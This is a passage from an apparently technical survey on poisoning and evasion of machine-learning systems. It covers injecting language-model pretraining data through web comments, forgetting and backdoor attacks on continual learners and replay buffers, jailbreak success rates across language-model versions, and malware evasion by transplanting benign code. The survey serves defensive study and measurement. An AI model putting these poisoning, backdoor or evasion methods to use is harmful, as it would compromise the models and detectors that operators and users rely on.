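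An attacker who needs more documents can often get them by posting more. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text posted in a public comment section ends up in a language model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulated posts, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages:

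$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. If the attacker tried only pages with comment sections, about 6,300 would be enough. A program can post that many comments, and running it longer would place more documents. Advertisements would not work, because their text does not appear in the pages that crawlers save.

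### Limiting the attacker's time

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed limiting when an attacker can act instead of how much the attacker can add. Each training example has the form $(x, y, t)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ its label and $t$ the date on which it became available for collection. An operator might take this date from a website or from its own records of when it first saw the example. The attacker may insert any set of examples and remove any others:

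$$D' = (D_{\text{clean}} \setminus D_{\text{remove}}) \cup D_{\text{insert}}$$

Attackers can add or remove any number of examples. The model's only assumption is that they cannot set the dates directly. If an attack starts in March, it cannot add or remove examples dated before March. The attacker can still choose when to post something, or block somebody's upload and submit it again later.

Wang and Feizi measure an attack by its earliness and duration. If $D_{\text{poison}}$ contains every example inserted or removed, and data collection ends at $t_{\text{end}}$, then

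$$\tau_{\text{earliness}} = t_{\text{end}} - \min_{D_{\text{poison}}} t + 1$$

$$\tau_{\text{duration}} = \max_{D_{\text{poison}}} t - \min_{D_{\text{poison}}} t + 1$$

Suppose an operator collects data until the end of month 24, and the poisoned examples are dated from month 15 to month 20. The earliness is 24 − 15 + 1 = 10 months and the duration is 20 − 15 + 1 = 6 months. Neither depends on how many examples the attacker added.

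A learning method is robust on a test input up to an earliness of $\tau$ if no attack with that earliness or less can cause a wrong prediction. Robustness up to a duration of $\tau$ is defined the same way. For the same $\tau$, robustness to duration is harder to achieve, because an attack that began within the last six months cannot have lasted more than six months, but a six-month attack could have happened at any time in the past.

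To test this, Wang and Feizi used 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The model assigns each headline to one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. The headlines cover 71 months, numbered from 0 to 70, with an average of 2,703 a month. Testing starts in month 36, so that the first model has three years of data available. In this time-ordered evaluation, each month's headlines serve as a test for a model trained only on earlier months, and then become available for training.

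The result is the robust fraction, the share of the 91,329 test headlines on which the method stays correct under every attack within the limit:

$$\text{RF}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i=36}^{70}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i} r_\tau(x, y;\, D_0 \cup \dots \cup D_{i-1})}{\sum_{i=36}^{70} |D_i|}$$

Here $D_i$ is the set of headlines from month $i$, and $r_\tau$ is 1 for a headline if the method is correct on it under every allowed attack on the earlier months, and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0$, there is no attack and the robust fraction is ordinary accuracy. Nobody could try every possible attack, so the benchmark is most useful for methods with provable robustness.

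### Temporal aggregation

Wang and Feizi's own method, temporal aggregation, works by majority vote. Each month the operator trains one new model on the last $n$ months of data, keeps the older models, and lets the latest $k$ of them vote:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i} \mathbf{1}[f_j(x) = y]$$

Here $f_j$ is the model from month $j$, and $i$ is the current month. If two categories get the same number of votes, the method chooses the one with the lower number in the list of categories. The method requires little extra training for an operator who already trains a new model each month.

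The baseline, a single model trained on the latest month of headlines, is correct 54.09% of the time. With $n = 1$ and $k = 24$, a sizable share of predictions, relative to this baseline, is provably safe against attacks that began 8 to 11 months ahead or lasted 6 to 9 months.

The proof for earliness is short. An attack that began $\tau$ months ago can have affected only the latest $\tau$ models. In the worst case, all of these now vote for whatever category the attacker wants. The prediction $y$ therefore survives if, for every other category $y'$,

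$$\sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i-\tau} \mathbf{1}[f_j(x)=y] \;\ge\; \sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i-\tau} \mathbf{1}[f_j(x)=y'] + \min(\tau, k) + \mathbf{1}[y > y']$$

The sums count only the votes of models too old for the attack to have affected. The last term adds one vote if $y'$ has the lower number and so would win a tie.

Suppose all 24 models agree that a headline belongs under travel. The older models give travel $24 - \tau$ votes and every other category none, so the condition becomes

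$$24 - \tau \ge \tau + \mathbf{1}[y > y']$$

If the attack began 11 months ago, travel still wins by 13 votes to 11. At 12 months the vote is tied at 12, and travel wins only if it has a lower number than the attacker's category. Only the first category in the list is therefore guaranteed to beat every rival after 12 months of attack. At 13 months the attacker controls a majority of the votes.

Most votes are less clear. If the 18 newest models vote for travel and the six oldest vote for wellness, the attacker needs to convert fewer models. If the attack starts five months early, travel still leads by 13 to 11. If it starts six months early, the vote is tied and the result depends on the order of the categories.

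The operator can calculate this margin for each prediction from the votes alone, even if the training data are already poisoned. In that case, the margin shows how early an attack must have started in order to change the answer. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so it can protect a wrong answer equally well. The robust fraction excludes wrong answers.

When each model trains on $n$ months of data, one poisoned month affects $n$ models, and an attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect $\tau + n - 1$ of them. If all 24 models agree, an attack that affects at most 11 of them cannot change the prediction, so the longest safe duration is $12 - n$ months. The table compares this limit with the accuracy of a single model trained on the last $n$ months.

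| Months of data per model ($n$) | Safe duration if all 24 agree | Accuracy, all headlines | World news | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 months | 54.09% | 59.00% | 42.30% |
| 3 | 9 months | 53.77% | 46.59% | 49.30% |
| 6 | 6 months | 53.47% | 36.79% | 51.68% |
| 9 | 3 months | 53.43% | 31.39% | 54.20% |
| 12 | none | 53.15% | 25.56% | 57.28% |

For news headlines, training on one month is best for both accuracy and safety, because the news changes quickly and each month supplies thousands of labelled examples. The malware operator gets only 200 new labels a month, so with $n = 1$ each model would learn from just 200 apps. Training on a year of labels would give each model 2,400, but then even a unanimous vote of 24 models would not be safe against a single month of poisoning.

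The guarantee also requires the operator to train each model separately. Chen and colleagues detected malware better when they continued training from the previous month's parameters, but poisoned data from one month could then influence every later model. Wang and Feizi's 24 models still share a language model, RoBERTa, which turns each headline into numbers. The proof assumes that RoBERTa is clean. If an attacker had poisoned RoBERTa's training text, all 24 votes could change at once.

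### What old models cost

Wang and Feizi found that letting more old models vote reduced accuracy only slightly on average. Accuracy is likely to drop much more on anything new. A model trained before a category existed cannot vote for it, so a new category could take up to a year to win a vote if the older models agree on the same wrong answer.

The detector that Chen and colleagues simulated took one monthly update to recover after the Mecor ransomware appeared. With temporal aggregation, the first model to recognise Mecor would have had one vote out of 24. If the older models all classified it as benign, the detector would have missed it for about another year. Voting can't distinguish sudden changes caused by poisoning from those caused by accurate new data, so it delays both. An operator could catch known threats with hand-written rules in the meantime, but the guarantee wouldn't cover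 those rules.

### Where the dates fail

The assumption about dates fails when content changes after an operator has dated it. In a split-view attack, an image that a maintainer listed in 2021 can come from a server that an attacker bought in 2023. If the operator keeps the 2021 date, the attacker has in effect backdated the poison by two years without changing any timestamp. Similarly, a comment posted today under a 2015 article is dated 2015 if the operator uses the article's date for the whole page.

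Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. An operator can then reject any image that differs from the original, but this also rejects images that a website has only resized or compressed. By April 2022, about 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed since the collection's release the year before, and the researchers found nothing malicious in the sites they checked. For Wikipedia, they suggest copying articles in random order, or including an edit only after trusted moderators have had time to undo it.

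An operator can also date each example by when it was downloaded. Attackers cannot backdate that record, but a newly downloaded archive then counts as one month of data, however many years it covers, so the operator would have to wait almost two more years to train 24 models.

Correct dates do not help against a patient attacker. Wang and Feizi correctly note that nobody can start an attack in the past, and argue that time is therefore a better measure of an attacker's effort than the number of samples. But leaving a program running for 13 months may take little more effort than running it for one, and after 13 months the attacker could outvote even a unanimous set of older models. An attacker can also spread the poison over many retraining rounds so that no single month looks unusual.

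### Making a model forget

In ordinary training, an attacker who wants to damage a skill has to poison the data used to teach it. A continual learner can also lose the skill later, while learning something else, so the attacker can target that later training too.

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) tests this on image classifiers that learn five tasks in sequence. In one version, the model learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then twos from threes, and so on. The attacker wants the model to forget the first task but can add data only during the fourth and fifth tasks.

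The simplest attack adds mislabelled images from the first task to the training data. Liu and Ditzler tested it on a model that uses generative replay to preserve its performance on old tasks, which means it trains on imitations of old images produced by a second network. Poisoning 1% of the training data in the last two tasks cut accuracy on the first task from 87.1% to 22.9%, and poisoning 5% cut it to 4.3%. Accuracy on the other four tasks barely fell, so an operator who tested only recent tasks would have missed the damage.

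Wrong labels are fairly easy to find, so Liu and Ditzler designed a second attack, named PACOL, that leaves the labels correct. It makes small changes to images from the current task, choosing them so that training on these images moves the model's parameters in almost the same direction as training on mislabelled old ones:

$$\min_{X^{\text{adv}}}\; \text{dist}\Big(\nabla_\theta L(X^{\text{adv}}, Y_{\text{new}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{old}}, Y_{\text{wrong}})\Big)$$

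The search uses projected gradient descent, the method described earlier for evasion, with a limit on how much each pixel may change. At 1% poison, accuracy on the first task fell from 87.1% to 71.9%. An attacker who did not know the model and used a surrogate still reduced accuracy to 72.5%.

PACOL does less damage than wrong labels but is much harder to detect. On a set of handwritten zeros and ones, a filter that flags images unusually far from the rest caught 98.5% of the mislabelled images at its highest setting but only 7.8% of PACOL's. The damage also depends heavily on the data. On a version of CIFAR-10, 1% poison lowered accuracy on the first task by less than two points with either attack.

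### Corrupting stored examples

Some replay methods keep real old examples in a replay buffer. This is a problem for the time-based model because someone with access to the buffer can alter a three-year-old example today without changing its date. The altered example then enters every later update, whereas temporal aggregation with $n = 1$ uses each example in only one model.

An attacker may not even need to alter the examples. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, consider an insider who controls only which stored examples the system replays. They assume that the operator checks two things, the number of examples replayed and the mix of classes among them. If $p_0$ is the normal mix and $u$ estimates how much harm it does to replay more of each class, the attacker chooses a mix $p$ that solves

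$$\max_p\; \langle u, p\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Div}(p\,\|\,p_0) \le \delta$$

The limit $\delta$ is the largest difference from the normal mix that the operator's check allows. One measure of difference is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose there are ten classes, each making up 10% of the replayed examples, and the check allows a total variation of 0.1. The attacker could double one class to 20% and stop replaying another. The model would then gradually forget the missing class, even though every stored image and label was still correct.

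The attack reduced final accuracy and increased forgetting for four replay methods on several image collections. A version using total variation did more damage, but checks on individual classes caught it more easily. A version using Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two mixes, went largely undetected. Operators testing replay should therefore measure how often each class appears as well as the overall difference.

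Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, measured the effect of letting an attacker rewrite a network intrusion detector's replay buffer. They trained the detector in four rounds on CICIDS2017, a collection of network traffic recorded in 2017. The first round contained benign traffic and one type of attack, and each later round added two more types. The detector classified 99.95% of the test traffic correctly with clean replay, but only 0.52% with no replay or other protection against forgetting.

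The first attack gave every stored example a wrong label. Accuracy fell to 0.53% when the buffer held 1% of each class's training data, and a larger buffer made no real difference. The 1% refers to the size of the buffer. The attacker changed every label in it, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an attacker changed only a few.

The collapse also depends on how the rounds were arranged. Benign traffic appeared only in the first round, so after that the detector could learn about it only from the buffer. The poisoned detector scored about as well as one that got only the last round's attack types right, and those make up 0.52% of the test traffic. Real networks produce benign traffic every day, and when Ariffin and colleagues included it in every round, a detector without replay still got 77% of the final test right. They did not repeat the poisoning attacks in that arrangement,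 where wrong labels in the buffer would probably do less damage.

Their second attack was a backdoor. They changed the recorded timing of network packets in some stored examples and labelled these examples benign. An attacker could later reproduce this timing by sending packets at a chosen pace. Overall accuracy stayed at 99.92% with the smallest buffer and was 97.76% with the largest. The F1 score averaged over the classes fell further, from 0.996 to 0.893 with the largest buffer, because this average gives rare attacks the same weight as common benign traffic.

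Ariffin and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 95% to 100%, but three of their nine measurements were above 100%, and the highest was 220%. They subtracted the clean detector's errors from the poisoned detector's errors and divided by the number of triggers added in that round, instead of directly counting the triggered inputs that the detector called benign. One of the measurements above 100% used only 20 triggered examples, so ordinary differences between two trained models could distort it. The test data also kept triggers from earlier rounds, which added errors without increasing the divisor. The other six measurements are possible values, but they come from the same indirect method. A more reliable test would start each round with a fresh copy of the test data, add the trigger to attack traffic that the detector normally catches, and count how much of it gets through.

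## Comparing a new version with the one it replaces

After retraining a model, an operator must decide whether the new version should replace the old one. The simplest way is to compare their average errors on the same test set, but the average can improve even if the new version fails on inputs the old one handled correctly. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 apps, the old version of a malware detector gets 100 wrong and the new version gets 90 wrong. The update may have corrected 10 mistakes and added none, or corrected 60 and added 50.

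The second update is worse for security because attackers can return to old malware. Ghiani and colleagues point out that a few families of Android malware stay in circulation for years, and that their developers reuse or slightly modify old samples. Lists of known files catch exact copies, but the operator needs the model to catch modified ones.

### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for an input that the old version classifies correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such inputs in a test set of size *n*:

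$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i \;\text{ and }\; \hat y_{\text{new}}(x_i) \ne y_i\right]$$

A positive flip is an input that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right, and a negative flip is the opposite. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so the same change can come from few flips or many.

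Some flips come from chance in training. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test photographs. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would leave average accuracy unchanged, but the new copy would misclassify some photographs that the old one got right, amounting to 5.2% of the test set. Replacing a much older and weaker network with this one greatly reduced the average error but still caused negative flips on about 3% of the photographs.

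Flip rates are hard to compare across data sets, because a model that makes few errors cannot have many flips. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the rate by the one to expect if the two versions made unrelated errors:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1-E_{\text{old}})\,E_{\text{new}}}$$

Two training runs of a smaller network had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. If their errors were unrelated, 21.1% of inputs would be negative flips, meaning the first version gets them right and the second gets them wrong. The measured rate was 6.44%, about 30% of that figure.

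Ghiani and colleagues measured flips in Android malware detectors that they updated with three months of apps at a time. With one continual learning method, which penalises changes to important parameters, an update made the detector miss an average of 3.40% of malware samples that the previous version had caught. When they trained on all old and new data together, the figure was 1.16%. Flips on benign apps were rarer, at 0.49% with the first method, but benign apps outnumbered malware nine to one, so 10,000 apps would produce about 34 newly missed malware samples and 44 new false alarms. An operator should count the two separately because they do different harm.

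Negative flips become more common when a model has to learn new categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). In another test by Ghiani and colleagues, a classifier learned to distinguish 100 malware families, ten at a time. With the same continual learning method, the negative flip rate reached 9.76% at the worst update.

### Robustness negative flips

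A new version can also classify an input correctly as it stands but become easier to attack on that input. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define a robustness negative flip as an input on which no attack was found against the old version but one succeeds against the new version. The rate is

$$\text{RNFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x_i+\delta_i^{\text{old}}) = y_i \;\text{ and }\; \hat y_{\text{new}}(x_i+\delta_i^{\text{new}}) \ne y_i\right]$$

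The tester searches for $\delta_i^{\text{old}}$ by attacking the old version and for $\delta_i^{\text{new}}$ by attacking the new one, within the same limit. The second search is essential. If the tester reused the attacked images from the old version, many would fail to fool the new one only because the attack had followed the old version's gradients, and the new version would look more robust than it is.

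Angioni and colleagues treated each pair of seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench as an update. They attacked 2,000 test images with 50 steps of Auto-PGD, changing each colour value by up to 8/255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips.

In the update from the model they call M3 to the one they call M5, robust error, the share of images on which the attack succeeds, fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. Yet 6.30% of the images lost their protection. In counts:

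| | M5 resists the attack | M5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| M3 resists the attack | 1,043 | 126 |
| M3 fails | 144 | 687 |

The update protected 144 images that had been vulnerable and exposed 126 that had been protected, for a net gain of 18. Those 126 are 10.8% of the 1,169 images that M3 protected, and this percentage is more useful than the net gain to someone who relied on the old version. If the two models' failures had been independent, about 475 images would have lost protection, so the models share most of their weaknesses.

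These models differ in architecture and training method, and M5 comes from a 2019 paper and M3 from a 2020 one, so they are not successive retrainings of one system on new data. A monthly update that continues from the old parameters might cause fewer flips, or more if the new data differ a lot from the old. Angioni and colleagues expect the same problem in malware and spam detection but did not test it there.

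The flip rate also depends on the quality of the attack. Robust accuracy measured by attack can be too high but not too low, while a robustness negative flip rate can be wrong in either direction. If the attack fails to find a weakness in the old version but finds it in the new one, the tester counts a loss of protection that did not happen. If it fails to find a weakness in the new version, the tester can miss a real loss. A stronger set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, would reduce both errors without ruling them out.

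### Training a new version to keep old protection

An operator could avoid all flips by keeping the old model, but would then get no improvement. Positive-congruent training, the method of Yan and colleagues, instead encourages the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. For each training image it minimises

$$L(y, f(x)) + \lambda\left(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x) = y]\right) D\left(f(x), f_{\text{old}}(x)\right)$$

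The first term is the ordinary loss of the new model *f*. In the second, *D* measures the distance between the two models' output scores, and $\lambda$ sets the overall weight of imitation. Each image has weight $\alpha$, or $\alpha + \beta$ if the old model classified it correctly. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, imitation counts three times as much on those images as on the others. Between two training runs of the same network, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

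It can also make a detector miss more malware, which leaves fewer correct detections for the next version to lose. When Ghiani and colleagues added it to the continual learning method above, negative flips on malware fell from 3.40% to 1.19%, while the share of malware detected fell from 83.87% to 83.09%. On a second collection of apps, flips fell from 2.92% to 1.75%, but detection fell more than before, from 85.01% to 81.18%.

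Positive-congruent training uses only unmodified inputs. Robustness-congruent adversarial training, which Angioni and colleagues propose, uses attacked ones and has three terms:

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \gamma L(y_i, f(x_i')) + \alpha D\left(f(x_i'), f_{\text{src}}(x_i')\right) + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x_i') = y_i]\, D\left(f(x_i'), f_{\text{old}}(x_i')\right)$$

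Here $x_i' = x_i + \delta$ is the attacked image.

- The $\gamma$ term is ordinary adversarial training, which teaches the model to classify attacked images correctly.
- The $\alpha$ term keeps the model close to $f_{\text{src}}$, a more robust model that somebody has already trained and that the operator wants to adopt. Training also starts from its parameters.
- The $\beta$ term pulls the model towards the old version, but only on attacked images that the old version classifies correctly.

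The three weights sum to 1, so more imitation of the old version leaves less weight for everything else. Angioni and colleagues also tried simply adding attacks to positive-congruent training. For the update from M3 to M5, the results were:

| New version | Error without attack | Negative flips | Robust error | Images that lost protection | Images that gained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 unchanged | 12.89% | 3.34% | 40.65% | 126 | 144 |
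| Positive-congruent | 6.77% | 1.20% | 66.10% | 522 | 31 |
| Positive-congruent with attacks | 9.80% | 2.10% | 47.55% | 219 | 99 |
| Robustness-congruent | 11.25% | 2.30% | 40.45% | 120 | 142 |

Positive-congruent training nearly halved the errors on unmodified images and cut ordinary negative flips by almost two thirds, but it removed much of M5's robustness. An operator who tested only on unmodified images would have chosen the version that is by far the easiest to attack.

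Robustness-congruent training avoided that damage, but only six fewer images lost protection than when M5 was installed unchanged. Over the ten updates that Angioni and colleagues tested, it reduced the robustness negative flip rate by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or about four images in 2,000, and raised robust error by 0.29 points. In three of the ten updates, it produced more robustness negative flips than installing the new model unchanged. Its clearest benefit was fewer mistakes on unmodified images, with little loss of robustness.

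### Flips in language-model updates

Language models show the same pattern on ordinary questions. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two generations of Meta's Llama model on a test of everyday language understanding. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates of small open models. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions rose by 2.1 points, yet the new model got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu report this as 29.3% because they divide by the questions that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues' definition divides by all the questions, which gives 12.2%. On school mathematics problems,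 the new model got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 that the old model had answered correctly. The exam questions were much harder for these models, so some of the 365 were probably lucky guesses by the old model.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain amounts to three problems out of 164, and Sheng and Lu had picked the warning signals after seeing the results.

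A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer from each version is an unreliable way to count the questions on which they differ. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each. Average accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher for Llama 3.1, which did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing one answer per question from each version missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise.

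However, Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change was low, at about two answers in ten. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers from the model will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. The method therefore overcounts changes on questions where the model is unsure. Many of the changes were much larger than the threshold, with a median of five answers in ten.

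A model's answers to the same attack also vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when a model answered the same jailbreak prompt ten times, the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest for nearly one prompt in five.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closest to a test of robustness negative flips in a commercial product. Franco attacked Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated methods that wrote new prompts for each version. Of the 15,652 attempts on each version, 426 (2.72%) succeeded against Fable 5 and 1,282 (8.19%) against Fable 5.1. At least 856 combinations of request and method must therefore have failed against Fable 5 and succeeded against Fable 5.1, a robustness negative flip rate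 of at least 5.5%.

Two differences between the tests make that figure uncertain. Franco used a different and possibly stronger model to attack Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply cannot be harmful. Among attempts that got a reply, one method had fairly close success rates of 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The other method, which rewords a request once to make it more persuasive, had rates of 0.7% and 9.5%.

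*SoK* (2026), a survey of language models released from 2023 to 2025, found that recent generations were much more robust than earlier ones. An operator cannot tell from this long-term trend whether the next update will be an improvement. Changing other parts of the system can also cause flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the flips that occur when an operator replaces only the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read.

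### A release test

To use these measures in a release decision, the operator attacks both versions on the same *n* inputs, with the same limit and the same effort. Let *b* be the number of inputs that lose protection and *c* the number that gain it. The change in robust accuracy and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

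For the update from M3 to M5, *b* is 126 and *c* is 144, which gives a gain of 0.9 points, plus or minus 1.6. The interval runs from −0.7 to 2.5 points, so 2,000 images are too few to establish that M5 is more robust than M3. If the rates stayed the same, establishing this would take about 6,400 images. The formula accounts for both versions being tested on the same images. If the tester treated the results as two separate samples, the margin would be about 3 points instead of 1.6.

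The robustness negative flip rate $p = b/n$ needs its own interval:

$$p \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here it runs from 5.2% to 7.4%. The operator can then release the new version only if it meets two conditions:

1. The lower end of the first interval is above the largest average loss the operator will accept.
2. The upper end of the second interval is below the largest acceptable flip rate.

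If the operator accepts an average loss of up to 1 point and a flip rate of up to 5%, M5 is within the first limit but exceeds the second. The operator should set both limits before seeing the results. A flip limit of zero would block almost every update, since even two training runs on the same data produce different models. A zero limit can still be reasonable for a short list of inputs that the model must classify correctly, such as samples of a ransomware family that is currently spreading. If the list is short, finding no flips is only weak evidence that the true flip rate is low. With 300 representative samples and no flips, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

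Both intervals assume that the inputs are independent. Fifty variants of one malware program may all flip together, so they give much less information than fifty unrelated programs. The operator can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole malware families at random from the test set, recalculating the rates each time, and using the spread of the results as the interval. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a system that learns when to decline to answer. The threshold for declining depends on how many previously correct answers would be lost, measured on groups of images kept out of training.

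The intervals also don't account for randomness in the attack. To estimate it, the tester can attack the old version twice from different random starting points and count the images that resist the first attack but not the second, which look like flips even though the model has not changed. If there are many such images, the tester should run more attacks on both versions and count an image as protected only if every attack fails. With a language model, the tester should also collect the same number of responses per prompt from each version, because each extra response is another chance to fail.

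If an operator trains several candidate versions and picks the one with the fewest flips, that version's low count will be partly due to luck. The version therefore needs a second test on inputs that the operator did not use to make the choice.

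## Measuring evasion of a deployed model over time

A release test uses inputs that the operator already has. After release, the model receives apps written after it was trained, some from attackers who keep changing an app until it passes. To estimate how often evasion will succeed after deployment, a tester has to keep the data in date order and limit the attacker to what an outsider can do.

### Keeping the future out of training

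Many studies split their data at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, the tester divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split puts members of almost every family into the training set. A detector tested this way on apps from 2014 would already have trained on some samples of the Mecor family, whereas the detector that Chen and colleagues simulated had trained on none when it first encountered Mecor.

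*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much worse malware detectors do on apps newer than their training data, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. DREBIN, a linear classifier that uses features such as permissions and network addresses, had an F1 score of 0.91 under cross-validation, but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. The score of MaMaDroid, which models how the functions in an app call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

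They set three rules for a time-ordered evaluation:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If the malware is older, a detector can score well by recognising old apps, for instance because they never call functions that Android added later.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

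The third rule matters because the F1 score depends on the share of malware in the test set. A poor detector might catch 60% of malware and wrongly flag 10% of benign apps. On 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps, it makes 600 correct detections, 400 misses and 900 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.48. If the tester keeps only 111 of the benign apps, false alarms drop to about 11 and the same detector scores 0.74. MaMaDroid scored 0.96 with correct dates when malware made up 90% of both the training and test sets.

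Pendlebury and colleagues chose a malware share of 10% for Android because estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%. In *TESSERACT*, a later version of the work with twice as many apps, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) warn against treating 10% as universal, since malware is the majority in some other settings, such as software downloads. An operator may still use a different share in training. A larger share makes a detector catch more malware but also raise more false alarms.

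To summarise performance over *N* test periods, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1}{2} + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \frac{f_N}{2}\right)$$

Here $f_k$ is a measure such as the F1 score in period *k*, and the first and last periods count half. For monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is (0.45 + 0.7 + 0.25)/2 = 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month gets the same result, so readers still need the monthly scores. Over 24 months, a deep-learning detector scored 0.64 and DREBIN scored 0.58, but DREBIN was better for the first few months. An operator who retrains every quarter might reasonably prefer DREBIN.

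### When correct dates are not enough

Results can differ between two data sets that both follow all three rules. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran five detectors on two well-known Android collections covering 2014 to 2018, and F1 scores were consistently higher on one of them. In that collection, an app counted as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, while the threshold in the other was four. Malware that many engines flag is probably easier to detect.

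The collections also dated apps differently. One used the date somebody first submitted an app to VirusTotal, and the other used a date stored inside the app, which the developer can alter. Chow and colleagues compared VirusTotal's dates with the dates apps appeared in the Google Play Store. For malware from 2023, the VirusTotal dates matched no better than random later dates. The researchers recommend using the publication date, because a detector for an app store has to judge apps as they arrive, including old malware that someone uploads again.

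They also warn of "temporal luck", where a detector looks good because the tester happened to choose a favourable year. Repeating the test with several training periods reduces this risk.

A language model's training data can bring later knowledge into a test even when the tester dates every file correctly. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 to write detection rules from Windows malware dated up to September 2019, then tested the rules on files from the following twelve months. Gemini's training data ran to January 2025 and could have included descriptions of the test malware, so the researchers repeated the experiment with malware first seen in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of it, compared with 94.2% in the original test, so memorised samples probably do not explain the result. The researchers had no new benign files, so they could not repeat the check for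 the false positive rate.

### Changing features and changing files

When an attacker changes an image's pixel values, the result is still an image. A malware detector reads features extracted from a program, and a changed list of features may not correspond to any working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a formal account of the difference. Let $z$ be a file and $\varphi(z)$ its features. A feature-level attack looks for a change $\delta$ such that

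$$\hat y_\theta(\varphi(z)+\delta) = \text{benign}$$

A file-level attack looks for a series of edits *T* to the file itself such that

$$\hat y_\theta(\varphi(T(z))) = \text{benign}$$

The attacker usually cannot work backwards from the desired features to a file, because feature extraction discards information. Gradients show which features to change but not how to edit the program.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing a file-level attack to specify which edits are available, how to check that the program still behaves as before, whether the result would look plausible to a person, and whether it would survive ordinary cleaning. An earlier attack added unused permissions to an app. The app still worked, but an operator could defeat the attack by ignoring permissions that the code never uses.

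Their own attack copies pieces of code from benign apps into malware. Each piece brings extra features, some of which may make the app look more suspicious, so the attack has to account for the total effect. It took minutes per app and evaded both DREBIN and a version built to resist evasion.

### Evading a detector with 20 queries

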